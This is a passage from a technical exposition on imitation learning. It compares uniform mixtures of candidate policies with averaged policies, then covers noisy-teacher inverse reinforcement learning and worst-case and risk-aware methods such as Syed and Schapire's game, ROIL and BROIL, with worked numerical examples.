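One of the 24 candidates is correct and the worst candidate has value 0, so the bound is 1/24, or about 0.042. The true value of the mixture is the average over the table: (1 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.25) / 24 = 1/4. The bound is six times too low because it counts the 14 partly right candidates as 0. With k contexts, each action appears in a given context in 1/k of the candidates, so the mixture has value 1/k while the bound is 1/k!. With ten contexts, the true value is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.0000003.

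A value of 1/4 is still poor, because the learner would do equally well by picking one of the four actions at random or by always taking the same one. Each action is right in one context out of four. The demonstrations help only by ruling out actions the expert never used. If there were 100 actions and the expert used four of them, picking at random from all 100 would earn 0.01, and the mixture would still earn 0.25.

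### What can happen in a single episode

The value of the mixture is an expectation, so the bound does not rule out episodes with no reward. With four contexts, the learner receives no reward in three out of four episodes.

How often the learner draws a candidate affects how its failures are spread out. If it draws a new one for each episode, it has about a 0.3% chance of failing 20 times in a row. If it draws one and keeps it, it has a 37.5% chance of picking one of the nine that are wrong in every context, and so failing in every episode. The expected value is 1/4 either way. Drawing a new candidate each episode is safer when the results add up over many episodes. It doesn't help when a single failure can do irreparable damage, because it makes at least one failure almost certain.

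*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) contains an example of a safety limit that holds only on average. Two simulated agents cross a 4 × 4 grid to reach the same target. Each collision costs 1, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.1. The paper's algorithm finds a randomised solution in which the agents collide once with probability 0.1. This satisfies the limit, although the cost in an episode with a collision is ten times the limit.

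### Why the state-by-state average is another policy

A learner might try to save work by averaging the candidates' action probabilities separately in every state:

$$\pi_{\text{avg}}(a\mid s,x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\pi_i(a\mid s,x)$$

Tennenholtz and colleagues note that the uniform mixture is generally not the mean policy. The mean policy averages the candidates state by state, so it gives each candidate weight 1/N even in states that candidate never reaches.

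Suppose a robot starts at a fork and chooses the left or right track. On either track it then makes ten decisions to stay or leave, and leaving ends the episode with no reward. One candidate goes left and stays at every decision there, but would leave at any decision on the right track. The other candidate goes right and stays at every decision there, but would leave at any decision on the left track. The true reward is 1 for reaching the end of the left track, and later rewards count in full.

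| Decision | Left-going candidate | Right-going candidate | Mean policy | State-by-state average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the fork | Left | Right | Left with probability 0.5 | Left with probability 0.5 |
| On the left track | Stay | Leave (never gets here) | Stay | Stay with probability 0.5 |
| On the right track | Leave (never gets here) | Stay | Stay | Stay with probability 0.5 |

The mixture earns 0.5. The state-by-state average also goes left half the time, but it then has to stay ten times in a row, each with probability 0.5, so it earns 0.5 / 1,024, or about 0.0005.

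If reaching the end of either track gives a reward of 1, both candidates always get 1, and so does the mixture. The state-by-state average has an expected reward of only 1/1,024. This is far worse than the worst candidate, so the average lacks even the weak guarantee that Tennenholtz and colleagues prove for the mixture.

The example relies on candidates that behave badly on the track they never take. A learner might instead keep a version of each candidate for every possible combination of choices on its unused track. At any decision on the left track, all the left-going versions and half of the right-going versions would stay. The state-by-state average would then stay with probability 0.75 at each decision and earn 0.5 × 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.028, when only the left track gives a reward. If every candidate stayed on its unused track, the average would earn 0.5. The mixture earns 0.5 in all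 these cases, but the value of the average depends on choices that no candidate ever makes and that the demonstrations therefore can't reveal.

The state-by-state average is also a mixture, but of many more policies. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) proves that a policy that randomises separately at each state and step has the same occupancy measure as a suitable random draw among deterministic policies at the start of the episode. The track example has two original candidates and 21 decisions, one at the fork and ten on each track, so the state-by-state average is equivalent to drawing one of 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) deterministic policies with equal probability. Only two of these are the original candidates. The others combine choices from both, and most of them leave the track they take at some point.

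Combining choices can also help. Suppose a robot has two attempts to unlock a door and earns 1 if either succeeds. One candidate would use the right key on both attempts, and the other would use the wrong key on both. The mixture succeeds half the time. The state-by-state average picks the right key with probability 0.5 on each attempt, so it fails only if it picks the wrong key twice, and it earns 0.75 on average. The candidate with the right key never makes a second attempt, because its first one succeeds. The state-by-state average does better because it includes what this candidate would have done on a second attempt, which the mean policy leaves out.

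These differences arise because the probabilities of successive choices multiply. A policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure but generally not in its action probabilities, so averaging the probabilities doesn't average the values. The two policies coincide when all candidates reach every state equally often. This happens in the four-context example, which has only one decision, so the state-by-state average also earns 1/4 there.

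### Averaging the actions themselves

When actions are numbers, such as steering angles or speeds, a learner could also average the candidates' actions. This produces a third policy, which may choose an action that no candidate would choose.

Suppose an obstacle 2 metres wide stands 10 metres straight ahead of a car that is 1.8 metres wide. One candidate steers 20 degrees to the left and the other 20 degrees to the right. If the car keeps to either heading, it is about 3.6 metres to one side when it reaches the obstacle and passes safely. The mean of the two angles is 0, so a learner that averages the actions drives straight into the obstacle. The car may still hit the obstacle when most candidates steer to the same side. If three candidates out of four steer left, the mean is 10 degrees to the left, which moves the car only about 1.8 metres sideways, less than the 1.9 metres it needs to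 get past.

A learner can average actions without being designed to. If it fits a single angle to data by minimising the squared error, the best prediction is the mean of the recorded angles. The equivalent policy in Laroche and colleagues' result for continuous actions instead averages the probability densities of the actions, weighted by how often the original policy visits the state. At the first decision in the car example, it would steer 20 degrees left or 20 degrees right and never choose 0.

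Averaging the actions works better than the mixture when intermediate actions are good compromises. Suppose the right speed is 40, the two candidates choose 40 and 60, and the penalty is the square of the error. The mixture has a penalty of 0 half the time and 400 the other half, for an average of 200, while driving at 50 has a penalty of 100. Averaging actions therefore requires some knowledge of the task, at least whether the actions between two acceptable ones are also acceptable.

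### A mixture of teachers who nearly agree

The uniform mixture can do much better when every policy in it is nearly right. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study a learner that observes many teachers with slightly different goals. The reward is a weighted sum of d features of the state and action, with true weights w*. Teacher i instead has weights w* + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is random noise, and follows a policy optimal for those weights. The learner sees one recording from each teacher and is judged by its reward under w*. The teachers' policies come from different people, unlike the policies in a candidate set.

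Small errors in the weights can't make a teacher's policy much worse than the optimal policy π*. Let μ(π) be the vector of average features under a policy, discounted and multiplied by 1 − γ, so that the policy's value is w*·μ(π). Teacher i's policy πᵢ is at least as good as π* under the teacher's own weights. Under the true weights, its loss therefore satisfies

$$v(\pi^*)-v(\pi_i)\;\le\;\eta_i\cdot\big(\mu(\pi_i)-\mu(\pi^*)\big)$$

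If all features lie between −1 and 1, the two vectors μ differ by at most 2 in each coordinate. If the noise in each weight has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the expected loss is at most 2dσ. The same bound applies to the mixture, because its value is the average of the teachers' values. With five features and σ = 0.01, the mixture's expected loss is at most 0.1. The published bound contains extra terms for heavy-tailed noise, which are unnecessary for the expected loss because the mean of a square root never exceeds the square root of the mean.

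Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which the loss grows in proportion to dσ. There is one decision, and only the first of d features has any true weight. One action has a useful amount of this feature. For every subset of the other features, there is an action that has exactly those features and is worthless under the true weights. A teacher's noise makes about half of the worthless features look valuable, and some action combines exactly those. With 100 features and σ = 0.01, that action appears to be worth about 0.4 on average.

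Noothigattu and colleagues set the useful action's reward at dσ/2, which is 0.5 here. At that reward, only about 4% of teachers would be misled, and the share shrinks as d grows. Halving the reward to 0.25 fixes the example, because nearly every teacher then picks a worthless action and the mixture loses almost the full 0.25.

The learner doesn't observe the teachers' complete policies, so it can't run the mixture directly. It can instead find a policy whose average features match those in the recordings, because two policies with the same average features have the same value. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this policy's value is close to the mixture's if there are enough teachers and the recordings are long enough. With five features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 in value and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 133,000 teachers and 40 steps from each.

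Far fewer recordings were enough in their simulations. With 50 recordings of 30 steps each, a feature-matching algorithm and the mixture earned nearly identical rewards in two tasks on a 10 × 10 grid. More disagreement among the teachers (a higher σ) lowered both methods' rewards. When σ rose from 0.5 to 1, the mixture's total discounted reward fell from 14.27 to 9.84 in a sailing task and from 3.93 to 0.39 in a milk-fetching task.

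### Whether an algorithm can beat the mixture of teachers

More teachers do not remove the mixture's loss, because some of them will always have suboptimal policies. Noothigattu and colleagues claim that in the worst case no algorithm can do better than the mixture, even with unlimited data. Their argument uses a single decision with three actions, whose features are similar to these:

| Action | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Reward with true weights (1, 1) |
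|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| c | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Action a is the best compromise, but a teacher who overrates the first feature may prefer b, and one who overrates the second may prefer c. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, about a third of the teachers choose each action. Adjusting the features slightly makes the shares exactly equal, and the mixture then earns (2 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 1.33.

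Noothigattu and colleagues hide which action is best by using six features in three pairs. Only one pair has any true weight, and a different action is best for each pair. They argue that the teachers divide equally among the three actions whichever pair has the weight, so the data are the same in all three cases. Any algorithm must then choose some action with probability at most 1/3. If that action is the best one, the algorithm earns at most 1 + 1/3, which is no more than the mixture earns.

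This proof has an error. The theorem assumes noise in all six weights, but the proof calculates the equal shares as though the four irrelevant weights had none. The three actions have the same six feature values in different orders, so noise alone would favour each action equally often. The true weights make the best action more likely, and with Gaussian noise more than a third of the teachers choose it. A learner with enough data could then take the most common action. The proof works if the noise affects only the two features that matter.

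No other example can rescue the theorem for Gaussian noise of a known size in every weight. Suppose that two true weight vectors, w and w′, have different best policies but produce the same distribution of teachers' policies. Pair each teacher who starts from w with one who starts from w′ and has the same noise, and call their policies π and π′. Each teacher's policy is at least as good as the other's under that teacher's own weights. Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and gives

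$$(w-w')\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi')\big)\;\ge\;0$$

Both groups choose each policy equally often, so the average of the left side over all pairs is 0. The left side is never negative, so it must be 0 for almost every pair, which means both teachers are indifferent between π and π′. With continuous noise, this almost never happens unless the two policies have the same average features. But some pairs have so little noise that each teacher chooses the best policy for their own true weights, and these policies differ. This contradiction shows that unlimited data would identify the best policy.

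Noothigattu and colleagues' own experiments show that a learner can beat the mixture in a simple case. The task had one decision, three actions, two features and Gaussian noise of known size. Their algorithm estimated the true weights by finding those that best explained how often teachers chose each action. With 500 simulated teachers, it reliably found the best action even when few teachers chose it and the most common choice was wrong. It was less reliable when almost no teachers chose the best action or when the noise was very large. They have no comparable method for tasks with more than one state.

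## Computing a policy for the worst case

The uniform mixture earns the average of its candidates' values, which may be low. A learner that needs to avoid a bad outcome may prefer the worst-case policy, which maximizes the lowest value it could earn. Finding this policy takes more computation than drawing a candidate, because the learner has to search all policies, including many that resemble no candidate.

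### A game against the remaining possibilities

The search becomes easier to describe as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent then picks the reward function in the reward class 𝓡 under which that policy earns least. The learner's best choice solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ v_r(\pi)$$

This is useful even when nobody is working against the learner. A policy that earns at least 0.6 against the opponent also earns at least 0.6 under the true reward, provided the true reward is in the class. The opponent controls only the reward. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies a different problem, in which the worst case is over the environment's transitions.

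Suppose there is one decision and two possible reward functions. Going left gives a reward of 1 under the first and 0 under the second, while going right gives 0 under the first and 3 under the second. Either fixed choice could therefore give a reward of 0. Going left with probability 3/4 gives an expected reward of 0.75 under both functions, while an even coin toss guarantees only 0.5. Randomising helps because the opponent knows the learner's probabilities but has to choose the reward function before the learner draws its action. This matches the real situation, where the true reward is fixed before the learner acts. The guarantee is for the expected value, as it is for the mixture.

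The search is easier over occupancy measures than over action probabilities, because a policy's value is linear in its occupancies. The balance equations from the previous section, which define the valid occupancy measures, are linear too. If the reward class is a finite list r₁ to r_m, the worst-case policy therefore comes from a linear programme:

$$\max_{d,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\ \ge\ t\ \text{ for every } i,\quad d \text{ a valid occupancy measure}$$

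The number t is the guaranteed value, and the learner recovers the policy from the occupancies as before. Standard software can solve such programmes with many thousands of variables. Adding every weighted average of the listed reward functions to the class doesn't change the result, because a policy's value under a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest value under the functions being averaged.

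The four methods below differ mainly in what the opponent may choose and in whether the learner is scored on its value or on its margin over an expert.

### Beating the demonstrator under any weighting

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, scored the learner against the demonstrator. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. In a driving task, the features could be speed and distance from other cars, and the learner would not know how much each one matters. The learner estimates the demonstrator's average features μ_E from the recordings and looks for a policy that solves

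$$v^*=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \big[\,w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E\,\big]$$

The margin v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, its value would be the same if the opponent had to reveal its weights first. The learner could then plan for those weights, and the best policy for a known reward is at least as good as the demonstrator's.

Their algorithm finds the policy by playing the game repeatedly. It gives every feature a weight of 1 at the start and repeats four steps:

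1. Rescale the weights to add up to 1 and treat them as the reward.
2. Compute the best policy for that reward.
3. Compare that policy's average features with the demonstrator's.
4. Shrink every weight, shrinking it most for the features on which the policy beats the demonstrator by most.

The last step moves the reward towards whatever the latest policy neglected. After T rounds, the learner has T policies, many of them repeats. At the start of each episode, it picks one of the T rounds uniformly at random and follows that round's policy to the end.

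Here is a small case with two useful policies. The demonstrator scores 0.5 on both features.

| Policy | Speed | Distance | Margin if only speed matters | Margin if only distance matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fast 1/3 of the time, careful 2/3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

At equal weights the careful policy is better, so the algorithm picks it and slowly moves weight towards speed. With T = 100 and the published step size, it picks the careful policy for 27 rounds, then the fast one once, and after that picks the careful policy twice for every time it picks the fast one. In total, it picks the careful policy 75 times and the fast one 25 times. Choosing a policy at random from these 100 rounds beats the demonstrator by at least 0.1 under any weights, which is close to the best possible margin of 0.13.

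This output resembles the uniform mixture because it gives each of the algorithm's rounds equal probability, but the two policies end up with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. Neither policy has to be one that could have produced the demonstrations.

Syed and Schapire prove that, with high probability, the output's value is at least the demonstrator's value plus v* minus a chosen error ε, given enough recordings and rounds. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. If the learner can solve each planning problem exactly and the recordings are long, their formula gives about 9,300 rounds for 10 features and about 28,000 for 1,000, at γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1 on a value scale from −1 to 1.

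At least one of the policies in the mixture must meet the guarantee on its own, since an average can't exceed every value in it. But the learner can't determine which policy that is. In the driving case, it is the fast policy if only speed matters and the careful policy if only distance matters.

The learner can guarantee that it beats the demonstrator only if it knows the signs of the weights. When speed and distance might be bad rather than good, Syed and Schapire add a negative copy of each feature, which they say makes no real difference. The method can then cover these rewards too, but any gain over the demonstrator under one set of weights becomes a loss under the opposite weights. The best guaranteed margin is therefore 0, which the learner achieves by matching the demonstrator's average features. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) presents the algorithm in this form, as a way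 to make the largest difference between the learner's and the expert's occupancies small.

The method also requires the demonstrator's average for every feature the reward may depend on, and records that omit the context don't contain those averages.

Without a demonstrator, the same algorithm works with μ_E set to zero, and it finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over all permitted weights.

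### Rewards that make the demonstrator nearly optimal

Scoring the learner against the demonstrator can make it stick to the demonstrator's risks. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, use the demonstrations only to limit what the opponent may choose, and score the learner by its own value. A reward function remains possible if the expert's policy earns within ε of the best policy under it:

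$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon=\{\,w:\ w\cdot\mu_E\ \ge\ w\cdot\mu(\pi)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every policy } \pi\,\}$$

They illustrate the difference with a grid that has only two routes and two basic reward functions. The expert takes the top route.

| Route | Under the first reward | Under the second reward | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (the expert's) | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 |

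Under Syed and Schapire's criterion, the learner stays on the top route, because the bottom route would earn 10 less than the expert under the first reward. Huang and colleagues set ε at 25, and the top route falls only 20 short of the best under the second reward, so both rewards remain possible. The worst-case policy therefore takes the bottom route.

The answer depends on how much the learner trusts the expert. Weighted averages of the two rewards are also possible, and when they are included, the top route guarantees 90 − ε for any ε up to 20. If the expert was exactly optimal, both routes guarantee 90, so the learner has no reason to leave the expert's route.

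The expert's policy is within ε of the best policy under every reward that remains possible, so its worst-case value is within ε of the best worst-case value. A learner that knows the expert's policy and acts in the same environment can therefore raise its guaranteed value by at most ε by solving the game instead of copying the expert. Solving the game can help more in a new environment, where the expert's policy may not be defined.

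The set of possible rewards is defined by infinitely many conditions, one for every policy, so the learner can't write them all down. But it can test any reward function by computing the best policy for it. If that policy beats the expert by more than ε, the comparison gives a linear inequality that rules out this reward function and many others. Huang and colleagues combine such tests with the ellipsoid method, an algorithm that closes in on the solution of a linear programme by cutting away regions that can't contain it. They prove that this finds an exact worst-case policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but the method is slow in practice.

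Their faster algorithm plays the game in rounds, like Syed and Schapire's. Each player responds to the total of the other's past choices plus some random noise, and the output again draws a round at random. Updating a weight for each of the opponent's basic options would take too long, because these options are the corners of the set of consistent rewards, and there can be exponentially many. Syed and Schapire's opponent has only k options, one per feature. The guarantee is weaker as a result. With five features, each with an average between 0 and 1, the published bound requires about 11.7 million rounds for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

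In their 2018 experiments, an expert moved through a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the learner then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid that contained a fifth type. The worst-case policy favoured the same terrain as the expert and avoided the fifth type completely. A comparison policy, which gave the fifth type a random reward, did not completely avoid it.

The learner avoids the fifth terrain because of how the problem is set up. That terrain never occurs where the expert acts, so the demonstrations don't limit its weight, and the opponent always gives it the lowest permitted value, −1. The learner would avoid the terrain just as carefully if it were pleasant to walk on.

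In a second experiment, more demonstrations reduced this caution. The learner had to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a blue block to the left of the centre and a yellow block to the right. It did not know what passing either block would do. One expert had practised with only the blue block and kept to the right. With only this expert's policy, the learner stayed in a narrow range between the two blocks. A second expert had practised with the yellow block and moved past it freely. When the learner had both experts' policies, its range extended further to the right.

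### The middle of the possible experts

A learner may have no reason to think that the expert was close to optimal and only want to avoid doing much worse. Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ROIL*, short for robust offline imitation learning, let the opponent choose both the reward and the expert. The expert can be any policy that takes the recorded action in every recorded state, including policies that randomise elsewhere. The learner must choose from the same set Π(D):

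$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi(D)}\ \max_{\pi_e\in\Pi(D)}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \big[\,v_r(\pi_e)-v_r(\pi)\,\big]$$

This is a worst-case regret measured against a possible expert. The reward is again a weighted sum of k known features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Weights can be negative, so features may be good or bad.

Doko and colleagues reduce the opponent's choice to a linear programme, even though it multiplies an unknown reward by an unknown expert's occupancies. First, they replace policies with occupancy measures. A policy agrees with the data when its occupancy is zero for every action that differs from the recorded one in a recorded state, which is a linear condition. Next, they fix the learner's policy and treat the largest regret as a function of the reward weights. This function is the maximum of many linear functions, one for each possible expert, so it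 is convex and reaches its maximum at a corner of the permitted region. With k features, the region has only 2k corners, each with a weight of 1 or −1 on a single feature.

Write f_j for the average amount of feature j under a policy, and let M_j and m_j be the largest and smallest amounts that any possible expert could have. At the corner that rewards feature j, the learner's regret is M_j − f_j, and at the corner that penalises it, the regret is f_j − m_j. The programme becomes

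$$\min_{d,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\ge M_j-f_j(d)\ \text{ and }\ t\ge f_j(d)-m_j\ \text{ for every } j$$

where d is a valid occupancy measure that agrees with the data. The learner solves 2k ordinary planning problems to find the limits M_j and m_j, and then one linear programme. With ten features, that makes 20 planning problems.

Geometrically, each possible expert is a point whose coordinates are its average features. The learner looks for the Chebyshev centre, the point whose distance to the farthest expert is smallest, where distance means the largest difference in any one feature. Suppose the possible experts spend between 10% and 70% of their time on grass and between 20% and 30% on gravel. If the learner can spend 40% of its time on grass, its regret is at most 0.3. Any share of time on gravel between 20% and 30% gives the same worst-case regret, because the difference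 on gravel is then at most 0.1. The worst-case policy therefore need not be unique, and a learner that uses only this criterion may choose badly on every feature except the most uncertain one.

The solution t is a guarantee available before the learner acts, unlike the bound for the uniform mixture. The learner's value falls short of the expert's by at most t if the expert was deterministic, the records are correct, the transitions are known and the reward is in the class.

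The guarantee can be poor, as an example from Doko and colleagues shows. The agent starts in s₁ and moves to either s₂ or s₃, where it stays. Each step in s₂ gives a reward of 1 and each step in s₃ a reward of −1. The expert goes to s₂, and the dataset contains only the expert's action there. The learner knows that one of the two destinations is good but has no record of the decision in s₁, so the programme returns a policy that goes to each with probability 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the expert has value 0.9 and the learner 0. This loss of 0.9 equals the guaranteed bound t, and always going to one destination would risk a loss of 1.8.

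Every record comes from s₂, so a person would conclude that the expert went there. The basic method is designed not to use this inference, because the states in a dataset may not reflect where the expert usually goes. For example, a teacher might demonstrate only the difficult parts of a task.

Methods that rely on visit frequencies can fail in such datasets, even when the expert's action is recorded in every state. Doko and colleagues prove this with a two-state example. Suppose the expert's action in the first state leads to the second with only 1% probability per step, while another action leads there at once. The second state is permanent. At γ = 0.9, the expert spends about 92% of its discounted time in the first state, but if the dataset contains one record from each state, the split in the data is 50/50. A policy that takes the wrong action one time in ten matches this split to within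 about 0.05, while the expert's own policy is off by about 0.42, so a frequency-matching method selects a policy that sometimes takes the wrong action. ROIL's set of possible experts contains only the true one, so ROIL recovers it exactly.

When the dataset does reflect the expert's habits, the learner can use the frequencies as an extra restriction. It keeps only policies whose average features are within ε of the estimates f̂_j from the data. Doko and colleagues prove that, if at least one such policy exists, the chosen one satisfies

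$$v_r(\pi_e)-v_r(\pi)\ \le\ \max_j\big|f_j(\pi_e)-\hat f_j\big|+\varepsilon$$

for every reward in the class. If the estimates are off by at most 0.05 and ε is 0.05, the learner loses at most 0.1. The proof takes two steps: the learner's features are within ε of the estimates, and the estimates are within their own error of the expert's features. Neither step uses the fact that the learner chose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Any policy that passed the restriction would have the same guarantee, so this bound is evidence for using visit frequencies and says nothing about the benefit of solving the game.

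In 2024, Doko and colleagues tested the game itself on a 40 × 40 grid. Each square's colour was a feature with a random weight, and the agent's moves sometimes failed. An optimal expert policy chose the actions in the dataset. In the on-policy test, this policy also determined which squares the dataset covered, while in the off-policy test a random walk determined them. The datasets contained up to 10,000 records, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs.

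The main competitor was LPAL, a 2008 linear-programming method that Syed and Schapire developed with Michael Bowling. The version tested here matches the average features in the data. It did very well on-policy, where its estimates improved with more data. LPAL and the other frequency-matching method did poorly off-policy, and more data did not reliably help. ROIL worked well in both tests, though it was conservative with small datasets.

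The off-policy test suited ROIL when the datasets were large. The grid has 1,600 squares, so 10,000 records average about six per square, and a random walk of that length may cover most of the grid. If it does, few decisions remain uncertain, so the method has little to hedge against. The small datasets test worst-case planning better, and the basic method did worst on them.

### Between the average and the worst case

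The opponent in these games gives full attention to the worst reward in the class, however implausible it is. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, known as BROIL, let the learner use probabilities as well. It starts with a list of possible reward functions r₁ to r_N and a probability pᵢ for each, and maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[v_r(\pi)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[v_r(\pi)\big]$$

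The first term is the policy's average value over the list. The second, the conditional value at risk, is its average value over the tail, meaning the reward functions with total probability 1 − α under which the policy does worst. With 2,000 equally likely reward functions and α = 0.95, the tail contains 100 of them. The learner sets λ between 0, where only the tail average counts, and 1, where only the overall average counts. If the tail contains only one reward function, λ = 0 gives the worst-case policy for the list.

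A task from the follow-up work, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, shows how much the tail can matter. A robot can save time by crossing a region with an uncertain effect on its reward:

| Effect | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The average effect of crossing is +5, so a learner with λ = 1 crosses. The average is −500 over the worst 5% of cases, −270 over the worst 10%, and −135 over the worst 20%. Ignoring the time saved, the learner should cross at α = 0.95 only if λ is above 0.99, and at α = 0.8 only if λ is above about 0.96. Even a small weight on the tail keeps the robot from crossing, so the useful settings of λ depend heavily on the scale of the losses.

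The tail depends on the policy, because different policies do badly under different rewards. Brown and colleagues still obtain a linear programme by using a standard formula for the tail average. They add a threshold σ and, for each reward function, a shortfall zᵢ:

$$\max_{d,\,\sigma,\,z}\ \lambda\sum_i p_i v_i(d)+(1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)\quad\text{with}\quad z_i\ge\sigma-v_i(d),\ \ z_i\ge 0$$

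Here vᵢ(d) is the value of d under the i-th reward function, and d is again a valid occupancy measure. At the solution, σ is the value at the edge of the tail, and zᵢ measures how far each bad outcome lies below σ. Solving problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

At λ = 1 the learner optimises for the average reward function, whereas the uniform mixture averages policies. The best policy for the average reward earns at least as much, averaged over the list, as any other policy, including any mixture.

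Their first experiment in 2020 used no demonstrations. A factory could replace a machine's parts at a known typical cost or let the machine age, which was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. With λ = 1, the best policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third of four stages of wear and always did in the fourth.

The second experiment used an ambiguous demonstration. The grid had white and red squares with unknown rewards, and an exit in the bottom right corner. The learner saw one demonstration, which kept to white squares and left through the exit. It saw none starting in the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red squares, so it couldn't tell whether red was slightly worse than white or disastrous. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions according to how probable each was given the demonstration, and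 set α to 0.95.

With λ = 1, the policy took the shortcut through red. A cautious learner, with a low λ, can take the shortcut or avoid it, depending on whether "worst" means the lowest value or the largest loss against the demonstrator. When the learner measured its margin over the demonstrator, a low λ made it avoid red altogether. When it measured its own value, it crossed a red square on the far right even with λ = 0, because white squares might also carry a penalty and a long detour would cross many of them.

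LPAL also avoided red in this test, but it tried to fully match the demonstration's average features and moved so randomly that it often took a long time to leave. Both versions of BROIL did better than LPAL and a method that ignored risk, both on average and in the tail. This comparison favours BROIL, because the researchers scored every method on the same 2,000 reward functions that BROIL had optimised for. It shows that the optimisation worked, but not how the policies would do if the probabilities assigned to those functions were wrong.

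Linear programmes need a finite list of states and known transitions. Javed and colleagues removed both requirements with a version that learns by trial and error. The learner runs its current policy, scores the same episodes under every reward function on the list, and finds the edge σ of the tail. It then adjusts the policy to do better, giving each reward function the weight

$$p_i\Big(\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[\,v_i\le\sigma\,]\Big)$$

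where the bracket counts as 1 for a reward function in the tail and as 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, a reward function in the tail counts 4.8 times its probability and any other 0.8 times, so the learner pays six times as much attention to the rewards under which it currently does badly. Scoring episodes under many reward functions takes more computation but no additional practice.

A 2021 experiment tested this on a simulated robot that should collect rubbish from a white area and stay out of the grey border around it. The learner had only three pairs of human demonstrations, with the better one in each pair marked. The preferred demonstrations spent more time in the white area, so being there looked valuable in itself. The table gives averages per episode of 100 steps.

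| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in the grey border |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the recorded actions | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| A version of it that guards against unlucky episodes | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Planning for the single best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Planning for the average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| BROIL with λ = 0.8 | 8.4 | 0.1 |

Hedging improved actual performance here, as well as the guarantee. Many of the plausible reward functions gave the white area a negative weight, so a policy that stayed there did badly under them, and the only way to do well under all of them was to collect rubbish. Guarding against unlucky episodes under one reward function did not have this effect. The researchers reported results for the best of several values of λ, so a user who had to choose λ in advance could expect a somewhat smaller lead.

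### What it takes to be less cautious

Brown and colleagues argue that planning for the worst case makes agents overly cautious. An agent might avoid a patch of red floor because it could be lava, or a self-driving car might never join a busy motorway. How much caution is sensible depends on the stakes. Brown and colleagues think a car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, but they see less reason for a robot vacuum cleaner to avoid an unfamiliar floor pattern.

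The problem is most severe when the reward class is very wide. *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner that has no expert and allows the reward weights to point in any direction. The best policy for the worst case is then the one whose vector of average features is shortest. If a robot can stand somewhere that has none of the features, it should stand there and do nothing. Doing nothing is optimal for this objective, so the remedy has to be a narrower reward class.

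Doko and colleagues narrow the class of possible rewards by discarding those under which the demonstrator did badly. They draw reward weights at random and keep the 10% under which the estimated demonstrator comes closest to optimal. In the 40 × 40 grid, this pruning made the method less cautious and improved its results considerably. The demonstrator there was optimal, so the assumption that it did well held perfectly. With a poor demonstrator, the true reward may be among the 90% that the learner discards, in which case the guarantee no longer covers it. Sampling weakens the guarantee further, because it then covers only the sampled weights rather than every weight in the class.

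Visit frequencies are a second way to narrow the possibilities, and they would resolve the example with the even split. Using them requires assuming that the dataset reflects where the expert goes and that episodes start in the same places in deployment as in the demonstrations. ROIL's basic form was designed to avoid these assumptions, so a learner that adds them back loses some protection when the recorded states are unrepresentative.

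BROIL needs a probability for each possible reward. These probabilities come partly from the demonstrations, through a model of how often the expert makes mistakes, and partly from the learner's initial beliefs. In the red and white grid, the cautious policy judged by its own value went against the demonstration in one square because the model allowed for occasional errors. When the researchers assumed fewer errors, the policy followed the demonstration everywhere. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, bring initial beliefs into the kind of game that Syed and Schapire introduced. They add a term that keeps the opponent's cost function close to an initial guess. Without that term, their problem reduces to an earlier version of the game. The demonstrator need not be optimal, but a bad guess moves the opponent's cost function away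 from the true costs.

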